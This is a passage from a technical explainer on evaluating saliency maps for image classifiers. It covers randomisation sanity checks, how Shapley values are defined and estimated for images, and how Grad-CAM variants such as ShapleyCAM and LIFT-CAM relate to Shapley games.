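Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, the reverse of the 2018 result. The measure assumes that a random network should produce a more disordered map, which is plausible but not guaranteed. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. This probably reflects the measure more than the quality of Grad-CAM.

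Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the repaired versions scored highest in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, but the scores for all versions lay between 0.52 and 0.74. The maps from all ten methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and GradientSHAP, changed to some extent under randomisation. The randomisation test therefore no longer excludes any of these methods when used as a yes-or-no test, and it isn't reliable enough to rank them.

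*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows why it is useful to compare maps with several measures of similarity. It examined the map that a small vision transformer produces as part of its own calculation. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the new and original maps was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure to respond to the randomisation. Cosine similarity is a poor guide for maps without negative scores. For example, $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.92 although their rankings are opposite.

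The other precaution is to compare random networks with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) did this with Integrated Gradients on a weather-forecasting model and five randomised copies. The random models' maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained model's maps. The similarity among random models shows how much of the similarity between maps comes from the input and architecture alone. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.3 between a trained network's maps and a random network's maps is high or low.

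Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. The masked VGG network illustrates this, since Grad-CAM highlighted regions there that could not affect the output. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, found a similar mismatch in a network that recognises crop diseases. When they randomised the final stage and the classifier, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform, so the maps did depend on the weights. But when they removed pixels in the order of the trained network's Grad-CAM scores, the predicted probability fell more slowly than when they removed pixels at random (the areas under the curves were 0.356 and 0.225, where lower is better). They suggest that the evidence was spread over the whole leaf, so the network could do without the brightest region. Restoring pixels in the same order did slightly better than restoring them at random (0.932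 against 0.902).

### Shapley-based methods in the same tests

Researchers have run these tests on SHAP estimators, though less thoroughly than on gradient methods. In theory, exact Shapley values should do well. They add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, so if randomisation changes that difference, at least one value must change. They also depend only on the model's outputs, and Sixt and colleagues note that such methods avoid the loss of class information that affects modified backpropagation.

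*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised the last layer of a network and compared seven methods. SHAP had the lowest rank correlation between the old and new maps, at 0.11. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had 0.30, and removing one feature at a time had 0.49. Many SHAP estimators use random samples, and sampling noise alone would lower the correlation, so the gap between 0.11 and 0.30 doesn't measure how much more closely SHAP follows the model than the gradient does. A fair comparison would need to run SHAP twice on the unchanged network and measure how well the two maps agree.

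Other studies found similar results but have their own limits. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a faster way to estimate Shapley values for images, every method passed full randomisation, but the test used a simple network and synthetic images. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) reports that methods that remove features, including Shapley values, pass the cascading test.

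Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and three other methods to eleven vision models. Pretraining on a large image collection made the explanations depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve how well they covered the labelled regions. How much a SHAP map changes when the weights are randomised therefore depends partly on how much the network had learned.

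### Changes that should not matter

An edge detector would do very well at ignoring irrelevant changes, because its output doesn't depend on the model and barely changes when the image changes slightly. Stability is therefore useful only in a method whose maps also change when the model does.

The clearest cases are changes designed to leave the model's calculation the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe one such test, called input invariance, by Kindermans and colleagues. It requires that a map stay the same when the input is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model's output. Experiments on MNIST showed that such transformations could be used to manipulate explanations. In the simplest version, one adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network to cancel it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats any change in the map after such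 a shift as unwanted sensitivity.

The earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(0, 5)$, shows which methods have this problem. The output was 5, and gradient times input gave $(0, 5)$. If we add 2 to both inputs and change the function to $3(x_1 - 2) + (x_2 - 2)$, the output is still 5 and the gradient is still $(3, 1)$, but gradient times input gives $(6, 7)$. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero also give $(6, 7)$. If the baseline is also shifted by 2, to $(2, 2)$, they give $(0, 5)$ again.

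The problem therefore comes from keeping the old baseline of zero, which represented black before the shift but something darker than black after it. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation avoid this problem because, after the correction, every layer receives the same numbers as before. However, guided backpropagation can easily pass this test without explaining the class.

According to Lin and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that minor changes to a photograph can substantially alter its attributions without changing the prediction.

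A map can change a lot between two nearly identical images and still accurately show the network's sensitivity at each. For example, the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is correctly 0 at $x = -0.001$ and 1 at $x = 0.001$, although the output differs by only 0.001. Such maps can still be useless for explaining why the network gives both images the same label.

Methods that remove features give more protection against small changes to the image, as Lin and colleagues prove. Suppose that changing the image by a distance $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$. If a fixed baseline replaces the hidden pixels, the same limit holds for every partly hidden version of the image. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most $2L\delta$. This limit is larger if the method fills in hidden pixels with values that depend on the visible ones,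 because those values can change too. The gradient has no such limit, as the ReLU example shows.

In practice, the strength of the guarantee depends on the network. Selvaraju and colleagues made a network classify a photograph of a cat and a dog as an "airliner" by changing the image very slightly. Such a small change can alter the output greatly, so $L$ can be very large. Lin and colleagues found that training a network to have a smaller $L$ made its attributions more stable. They also note that people can alter models so that gradient or SHAP explanations mislead.

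## What does a Shapley value measure in an image, and how is it estimated?

A Shapley value measures how much the model's output changes, on average, when one part of an image becomes visible. The average covers every order in which the parts could appear, from a blank image to the full one. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

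### The formula and its axioms

The players are parts of the image, such as patches, and $N$ is the set of all $d$ parts. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are visible. Revealing part $i$ as well changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the part's marginal contribution to $S$.

Suppose the parts appear one at a time in an order $\pi$, and let $P_i^\pi$ be the set of parts that appear before $i$. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all $d!$ orders:

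$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

Many orders have the same set $S$ before $i$. The members of $S$ can appear in $|S|!$ orders and the parts after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders, so grouping the orders by set gives an equivalent formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With three parts, for example, part 1's contribution has a weight of 1/3 when nothing else is visible, 1/6 when only part 2 is visible, 1/6 when only part 3 is visible, and 1/3 when both are.

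Four axioms justify this formula. The dummy axiom gives zero to a part that never changes the output. Symmetry gives equal values to two parts that always make the same difference. Efficiency, the game-theoretic name for completeness, requires the values to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output for the full image minus the output for the blank one. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map therefore gives the exact Shapley map for the difference between the two logits, which is useful for comparing classes.

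Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four axioms for every value function. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with simple games, where the output is 1 if all the parts in some set $T$ are visible and 0 otherwise. Parts outside $T$ get zero by the dummy axiom. Parts in $T$ get equal values by symmetry, and these add up to 1 by efficiency, so each gets $1/|T|$. Any other value function is a weighted sum of simple games plus a constant, so linearity determines its values too.

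Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this theory to a wide range of explanation methods under the name SHAP. They argued that three properties are enough to determine the values uniquely: completeness, a value of zero for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's value can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features.

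Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A rule that always reveals the features in the order 1, 2, 3 has all three properties. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, it gives all the credit to $x_3$, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each, so symmetry is needed as well.

### Two games with the same answer

Two small functions illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of the averaging. In the OR game, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, either feature alone gives an output of 1. In the AND game, $f = x_1x_2$, an output of 1 requires both. In both games, the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

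| Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Fall in output when one feature is removed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

In the OR game, whichever feature appears first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half. In the AND game, the feature that appears second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each again gets one half.

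The OR game is the saturated function on which occlusion failed earlier. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses it to show that gradients, guided backpropagation and the removal of single features all give neither input any credit. If either of a cat's ears were enough for the label "cat", these methods could leave both ears dark, while Shapley values would split the credit between them. In the AND game, removing single features gives too much credit, because the scores add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1.

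However, the Shapley values are the same in both games, so they can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. If a Shapley map highlights two patches equally, hiding one might leave the prediction unchanged or eliminate it. The gradients in the table do distinguish the two games. The Shapley values are also one half each for $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where the features contribute independently.

The missing information is in the interaction between the features, which is the output with both visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for OR, $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for AND, and 0 for the independent case. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to such interactions. But an image with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs, which are hard to show in one heat map.

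### Choosing the players

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a player, the number of possible sets would have more than 15,000 digits. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 players, or roughly a million sets. Most image applications therefore use larger parts, such as square patches or segments of similar colour, and give every pixel in a part the same score.

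Using larger parts reduces the resolution and can also change the scores of parts that stay the same. Suppose a network outputs 1 when three patches are all present and 0 otherwise, so that $f = x_1x_2x_3$. Each patch has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a segmentation program merges the first two patches into one segment, the game has two players and each gets 1/2. The third patch's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the patch nor the network has changed.

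In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) treat the choice of players as the central decision. Their method extracts connected light and dark shapes at several scales and labels each one by size and geometry. The explanation can then be a sentence, such as "A large elongated structure and a small circular one supported the prediction." Since the labels mean the same thing in every image, users can also add up the scores for a whole class. They acknowledge that the method may work less well when a network relies on fine texture.

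The shapes can lie inside one another, which complicates the heat map. A pixel is visible if any shape that contains it is active. Suppose a small shape contains all the evidence and lies inside a larger one. Activating either shape reveals the evidence, so this is an OR game and each shape gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The heat map adds up the values of all the shapes covering a pixel. Pixels in the small shape therefore score 1, but the other pixels in the larger shape score 1/2, although they contributed nothing.

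Prabhakaran and colleagues also leave everything outside the extracted shapes visible in every test image, so evidence there can't receive a score. The scores add up to the change in the model's output from an image that still shows this background. This is a legitimate game, but its values measure something different from those of a game that starts with a blank image.

### What stands in for the hidden parts

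Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so the software has to put something in place of the hidden parts. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, list three common approaches. In the notation below, $x_S$ is the visible content and $x'_{\bar S}$ is the replacement for the rest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed baseline:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\\
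\text{random baseline:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big]\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]
\end{aligned}$$

A fixed baseline fills in the hidden parts from a single image, which may be black, grey or blurred. A random baseline fills them in from other photographs and averages the outputs. The conditional version also averages, but only over content that could plausibly surround the visible parts. Alkhatib and Lowry use a fixed baseline because it is simple and also suits methods that aren't based on Shapley values.

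The choice of baseline can change the result. In the AND game, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ changes the Shapley values from one half each to 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, because $x_1$ no longer differs from its baseline. A part of an image that looks the same as the baseline always gets zero, like the black ball in the earlier example. A blurred baseline has a similar problem with smooth areas such as a clear sky, which blurring hardly changes.

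Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score for the class is close to zero, so that the values can be read as shares of the output itself. They add that a score near zero isn't sufficient. Someone could alter a photograph very slightly until its score for "elephant" fell to zero, but it would still be full of content, and its details could show up in the map. They prefer a black image, partly because it gives cleaner edges than random noise, though this is a reason to think the map looks better, not that it is more faithful.

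Black or grey patches also produce images unlike anything in the training data. The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, so an image divided into 196 patches will, on average, have about 98 of them visible, scattered over a black background. Training on whole photographs does little to prepare a network for such images. It may react to the borders of the black squares, and the Shapley values will include that reaction. Sundararajan and colleagues only speculate that this could cause errors in the attributions, and the size of any errors will depend on the network.

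Random baselines don't solve the problem, since a patch of boat surrounded by pieces of kitchen is unrealistic too. Conditional filling avoids it in principle, but can give credit to parts of the image that the model ignores. Suppose a classifier detects only the boat, so $f = x_1$, and water ($x_2$) appears in exactly the photographs that contain a boat, which are half of them. With a baseline of zero, the boat gets 1 and the water gets 0. With conditional filling, the expected output is 1/2 when nothing is visible and 1 when the boat, the water or both are visible, because each implies the other, so the boat and the water each get 1/4.

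Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional method gave them non-zero values, while the fixed baseline gave them zero. Whether this is an error depends on what the values are meant to measure. The water helps a person predict the classifier's output but has no effect on the calculation.

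Conditional filling is also difficult. If no training image has a patch identical to one in the photograph, revealing any single patch leaves only the photograph itself to average over. The first patch revealed therefore gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every patch the same score. A practical version needs a second model to generate plausible content for the hidden areas, and that model's errors affect the explanation.

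Experts disagree about which version is best. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend replacing features independently for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues favour conditional values in risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on combinations that never occur. SHAP can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but to calculate them they suggest assuming that the features are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear. With both assumptions, the method amounts to using the average input as a fixed baseline.

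### Estimating the values by hiding parts

Permutation sampling, the most direct estimator, starts from the baseline, reveals the parts one by one in a random order, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with other random orders and averages the changes for each part. The estimates are correct on average, and their typical error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of orders. In the OR game, a single order gives one feature 1 and the other 0, and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.05. With 196 patches, 100 orders require nearly 20,000 runs of the network.

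The changes along any single order add up to the total change in output because the intermediate outputs cancel. The estimates therefore satisfy completeness exactly even after one order, when the individual values may be far from correct, so a user can't check their accuracy by adding up the scores.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the network on many masked images and looks for one score per part, so that the scores of the visible parts add up as closely as possible to the output:

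$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{S} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

The weight is infinite for the blank image and the full image, so the fit has to match both exactly. If the sum includes every possible set, the solution is the Shapley values, but in practice the software uses a sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the scores together needed fewer runs for a given accuracy than estimating each one separately.

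The regression's errors also contain information that the scores leave out. In both two-feature games, the regression predicts an output of 0.5 when one feature is visible, but the true output is 1 in the OR game and 0 in the AND game. The sign of the error would therefore distinguish redundancy from joint necessity, but a heat map shows only the scores.

Estimating Shapley values for a few dozen parts of an image now takes little computation. Prabhakaran and colleagues allow KernelSHAP up to 1,024 masked images per photograph. With about 50 segments, it took 0.82 seconds on average over three networks, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM. With their own shapes as players, it took 0.13 seconds, probably because there were fewer of them, since ten players have only 1,024 possible sets. Integrated Gradients took 1.64 seconds in the same comparison, although it usually needs fewer passes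 through the network, so the timings probably also depend on the software and its settings.

Hierarchical methods save time by arranging the image as a tree of regions. They can compare large regions first, then divide only those with high scores. Many of them estimate Owen values, which average contributions only over orders in which the members of a group appear consecutively. In tests by Prabhakaran and colleagues, ShapBPT, which builds its tree from the image's content, took 0.29 seconds.

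The tree used to compute Owen values affects the values themselves as well as the amount of computation, so they can differ from ordinary Shapley values. In the three-patch example, if patches 1 and 2 form a group, patch 3 must come first or last, which leaves four of the six orders. The last patch to appear gets all the credit. Patch 3 is last in two of the four orders, and patches 1 and 2 are each last in one, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each.

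Another approach is to train a second network to predict the values. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) does this with the same kind of weighted regression as KernelSHAP. The second network takes an image and outputs a score for each part. Training adjusts it so that the scores of the visible parts match the original model's output on masked versions of the image. Training doesn't require correct Shapley values. The trained network estimates the values for a new image in a single forward pass, which Jethani and colleagues report is orders of magnitude faster than estimating them separately for each image. ViT-Shapley applies a similar idea to vision transformers.

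Training still requires many masked images, but that computation is spread over all the images that users later want explained. The scores are also now the second network's predictions, and if a new photograph is unlike those used in training, the network may produce a familiar-looking map that doesn't match the classifier. Running KernelSHAP or permutation sampling on a few such images would reveal any large errors.

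### Estimating the values with gradients

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT, which replaces the gradient at each unit with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the OR game, a network can compute the output as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. From baseline to input, the number entering the ReLU falls from 1 to $-1$, and the number leaving it falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$, while the gradient at the input is 0. Passing this ratio back gives each feature its Shapley value, 1/2, in one backward pass.

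DeepLIFT doesn't always match the Shapley values. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. The standard DeepLIFT rule gives all the credit to the smaller feature, $x_1$. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT's separate handling of positive and negative contributions for such cases.

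DeepSHAP combines results from small pieces of the network. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines, which gives only approximate Shapley values. The result can depend on how an engineer has written the network. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, DeepSHAP gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, but if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values of the whole function are 1/3 each in both cases. The first set of DeepSHAP scores matches the Owen values above, but the user chose the grouping for the Owen values, while DeepSHAP's grouping comes from an arbitrary detail of the code.

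Integrated Gradients avoids this dependence because it uses true gradients, which are the same however the function is written. As a formula, its average along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ is:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the OR game, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so each feature gets 1/2. For the AND game, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each feature again gets 1/2. The scores satisfy completeness because the gradients along the line account for the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, the method needs more steps, a check that permutation sampling doesn't allow.

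Integrated Gradients is also a kind of Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing the change in each feature into $m$ small steps and treating every step as a separate player. A random order mixes steps from all the features, so as $m$ grows, almost every order stays close to the straight line on which all the features rise together. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of a feature's steps add up to a total that approaches its Integrated Gradients score. Economists call this limit the Aumann-Shapley value and use it to share the cost of a joint project.

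The ordinary Shapley value switches each feature from absent to fully present in one jump, so it can differ from Integrated Gradients. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, $x_1$ is the smaller feature along the whole line from the zero baseline, so every increase in the output comes from it. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Integrated Gradients identifies the feature that limited the output, while the Shapley values reflect that both features had to be present.

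With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the network on darker copies of the photograph, while ordinary Shapley values require running it on images with some parts visible and others black. Sundararajan and Najmi regard these mixtures as less realistic than the darker copies. But Sarpong and Commey point out that the darkest copies can lie outside the training data.

GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. For each sample it picks a random baseline and a random point on the line to the image, calculates one gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between image and baseline:

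$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Cedro and Chlebus describe a version that also adds random noise to the image. The method needs little enough computation to score every pixel separately, because a single backward pass provides the gradients for all of them.

Sarpong and Commey call GradientSHAP an estimator of the expected Shapley value, which is true only in the Aumann-Shapley sense. In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example with a baseline of zero and no added noise, it gives scores of 1 and 0 however many samples it uses. More samples reduce random error, but they don't make the scores converge to the average effect of hiding and revealing parts. The scores do match that average for a linear model, and Cedro and Chlebus say the approximation assumes independent features and a model that is roughly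 linear between baseline and image.

Image studies often use GradientSHAP under the general label of SHAP. For example, it is the only SHAP method that Cedro and Chlebus compare with Grad-CAM. Alkhatib and Lowry use GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and FastSHAP as separate methods in the same study. If a paper reports only that "SHAP" did better or worse than a gradient method, the comparison may be between two gradient methods. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know the estimator, the players and the baseline.

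## Is Grad-CAM an approximation to a Shapley value?

Yes, Grad-CAM can approximate Shapley values, but for a game whose players are positions in the network's feature maps, not parts of the photograph. Cai showed that a gradient-based estimate of the Shapley values in this game gives the same scores as HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also gives these scores if global average pooling follows the layer. LIFT-CAM and Shap-CAM also connect Shapley values to class activation maps. LIFT-CAM treats whole feature maps as players, while Shap-CAM keeps positions as players but uses a different definition of an absent player and estimates the values by sampling.

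### The game on the feature maps

Each player is one position in the feature-map grid, with the activations of all its channels. The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 by 7 positions, so there are 49 players. Removing a player sets its activations to zero, and the later layers compute the output as usual.

Let $X$ be the list of all activations in the layer, and let $X_j$ be the same list with zeros everywhere except at position $j$. For a set of positions $S$, let $X_S$ be the sum of $X_j$ over the positions $j$ in $S$. The value function is $v(S) = U(X_S)$, where $U$ is the output to explain.

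With 49 players there are about 560 trillion sets, so Cai approximates $U$ with a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that has the same value and gradient at $X$:

$$U(X_S) \approx U(X) + \nabla U(X) \cdot (X_S - X)$$

Adding position $j$ to a set changes the right-hand side by $\nabla U(X) \cdot X_j$, whichever positions are already in the set. The Shapley value is an average of these changes. Since they are all the same, the average is simply

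$$\phi_j \approx \nabla U(X) \cdot X_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_j}\, A^k_j$$

This is gradient times activation, summed over the channels. It is also Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM before the final ReLU. Grad-CAM averages the gradients before multiplying by the activations, so its scores generally differ from $\phi_j$. Cai defends the averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while activations preserve the layout of the image. With global average pooling, averaging the gradients makes no difference.

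If $U$ is a logit and pooling follows the layer, the Taylor expansion is exact, because the logit is a linear function of the activations. Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU then equals the Shapley values of this game up to a constant factor. But removing one position at a time would give the same scores, because in a linear game each position makes the same difference whichever other positions are present. Averaging over orders, the main reason to use Shapley values, therefore has no effect.

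The game does help decide where to apply the ReLU. Suppose a position contributes 3 to the score through one channel and $-4$ through another. Its Shapley value is $-1$, so it should be dark in a map of positive contributions. Some variants of Grad-CAM apply a ReLU to each channel before summing, which gives 3. Cai tested this on a photograph of a cat and a dog by mapping the class to which ResNet-18 gave the lowest probability, a kind of orchid. The variants with the early ReLU still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing.

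### The second-order correction

Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. This uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient for each activation changes when the other activations change. The estimate becomes

$$\phi_j \approx \nabla U(X) \cdot X_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\, X^\top H X_j$$

A variant called ShapleyCAM-H uses these scores directly. ShapleyCAM itself averages the corrected gradients, $\nabla U(X) - \frac{1}{2} H X$, over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with ordinary gradients.

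The AND game is $f = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations at two positions, both equal to 1. The gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the first-order scores are 1 and 1, which add up to 2 although the output is 1. The Hessian is $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, so the correction is $-\frac{1}{2}$ for each position. The second-order scores are therefore $\frac{1}{2}$ each, which are the correct Shapley values. The correction is exact for any quadratic function.

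In the OR game, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the output is constant near $(1, 1)$, so the gradient and the Hessian are zero there. Both estimates therefore give each position 0, but the correct values are again one half each. Adding more terms wouldn't help, because every higher derivative is also zero. An expansion around the full image can't capture what happens when both positions are absent.

This also limits the correction in real networks. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of its logit is zero almost everywhere. For the layer just before global average pooling, it is always zero. ShapleyCAM can still differ from Grad-CAM there because Cai explains the sum of the logit and the log probability, and the softmax can give that sum a nonzero Hessian.

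In the earlier two-class example with this output, the bottom-right position had a first-order score of about $-0.73$. The correction changes it to $-0.63$, close to the exact Shapley value of $-0.62$. The top-left position's first-order, corrected and exact scores are all 2. The ReLU sets the negative score to zero with or without the correction, so the correction does not change the final map.

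### Activations are not pixels

Even exact Shapley values for the feature maps may differ from the Shapley values of the image regions beneath them. Suppose all the evidence is in the left half of a picture and the right half is blank. Two neighbouring cells, one over each half, both respond to the evidence with an activation of 1, and the logit is their sum, 2. A game on the activations gives each cell 1, but a game on the two halves of the picture, with a blank baseline, gives the left half 2 and the right half 0. Enlarging the grid of cell values and laying it over the picture would therefore put half the credit on the blank side.

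The two games differ because the earlier layers have already processed the whole picture before any cell is removed. Neighbouring cells therefore still carry evidence from the part of the picture beneath a removed cell. The meaning of zero also depends on the layer. After a ReLU, zero means that a filter didn't detect its pattern, but the normalised activations of a Swin Transformer can be negative, so zero is not an obvious choice to represent absence.

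### Results on ImageNet

Cai compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using eight convolutional networks and four Swin Transformers. The main measure was ADCC, which combines three others:

- The average drop is the percentage by which the class's probability falls when the network sees the photograph multiplied by its heat map. Increases count as zero.
- Coherency is the correlation between the heat map and a new heat map made from the masked photograph, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
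- Complexity is the average brightness of the heat map. Without it, a map that was bright almost everywhere would score nearly perfectly, because it would leave the photograph almost unchanged.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus the complexity, and one minus the average drop. Higher is better.

Grad-CAM scored 77.10 and ShapleyCAM 77.22 on ResNet-18 at the layer before pooling, while random channel weights scored 45.36. ShapleyCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on all 12 networks at this layer, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points. Most of the gain on ResNet-18 came from slightly darker maps, as complexity fell from 38.84% to 38.68%. The average drop hardly changed (18.73% to 18.71%), so there is little sign that ShapleyCAM highlighted evidence that Grad-CAM had missed.

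The choice of output mattered much more. When Cai used the plain logit on ResNet-18, the average drop rose to 30.20%, but the maps were so much darker that ADCC also rose, to 77.80. The plain logit therefore did better on ADCC, the main measure, than Cai's combined output with the second-order correction.

The correction had a large effect in Swin Transformers at the first normalisation layer of the last block, where attention and other curved functions lie between the activations and the output. ShapleyCAM's ADCC there was 8 to 21 points higher than Grad-CAM's, but it was lower than the score for random channel weights on three of the four networks and only 0.2 points higher on the fourth. A quadratic approximation is probably still too simple for these layers.

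ShapleyCAM takes little extra time. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 contain about 100,000 activations, so the full Hessian would have about 10 billion entries. But the method needs only the product of the Hessian and the activations, which the software can get with one more backward pass, by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and the activations. Processing all 50,000 images took 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM and 30 minutes with Grad-CAM.

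*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, places ShapleyCAM among the methods that refine Grad-CAM's gradient. The results support that description. ShapleyCAM is a small adjustment to Grad-CAM and doesn't replace methods that run the network with parts hidden.

### LIFT-CAM and Shap-CAM

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat each whole feature map as a player. They replace an absent map with zeros at every position and use each map's Shapley value as its channel weight. Their method, LIFT-CAM, estimates these values with DeepLIFT in one backward pass. The estimates are exact if the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in ResNet. DeepLIFT can also handle saturation like that in the OR game.

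Jung and Oh compared the channel weights of LIFT-CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG16 with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders. The average cosine similarity on 500 ImageNet photographs was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM and 0.489 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's channel weights are gradients, while a feature map's Shapley value also reflects how strongly the feature occurred, so Grad-CAM's lower similarity doesn't mean that its maps are further from the Shapley values of positions.

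LIFT-CAM counts the strength of a feature twice. Suppose a network with global average pooling has two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, both with a class weight of 1. Each map has one active cell, in a different location, with activation 4 in the first map and 8 in the second. The maps' averages are 1 and 2, so the cells contribute 1 and 2 to the logit, and these are also the Shapley values of the maps. LIFT-CAM multiplies these values by the activations, which gives $1 \times 4 = 4$ and $2 \times 8 = 16$. The second cell therefore appears four times as bright as the first, whereas in Grad-CAM it appears twice as bright, which matches its contribution.

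LIFT-CAM nevertheless did somewhat better than Grad-CAM in Jung and Oh's tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its average drop was 29.15%, compared with 31.89% for Grad-CAM. More accurate Shapley values helped only slightly on these photographs. The average drop was 28.16% with weights from a single random order and 27.48% with 100 orders. The extra orders mattered more on PASCAL VOC, where the average drop fell from 22.93% to 16.71%.

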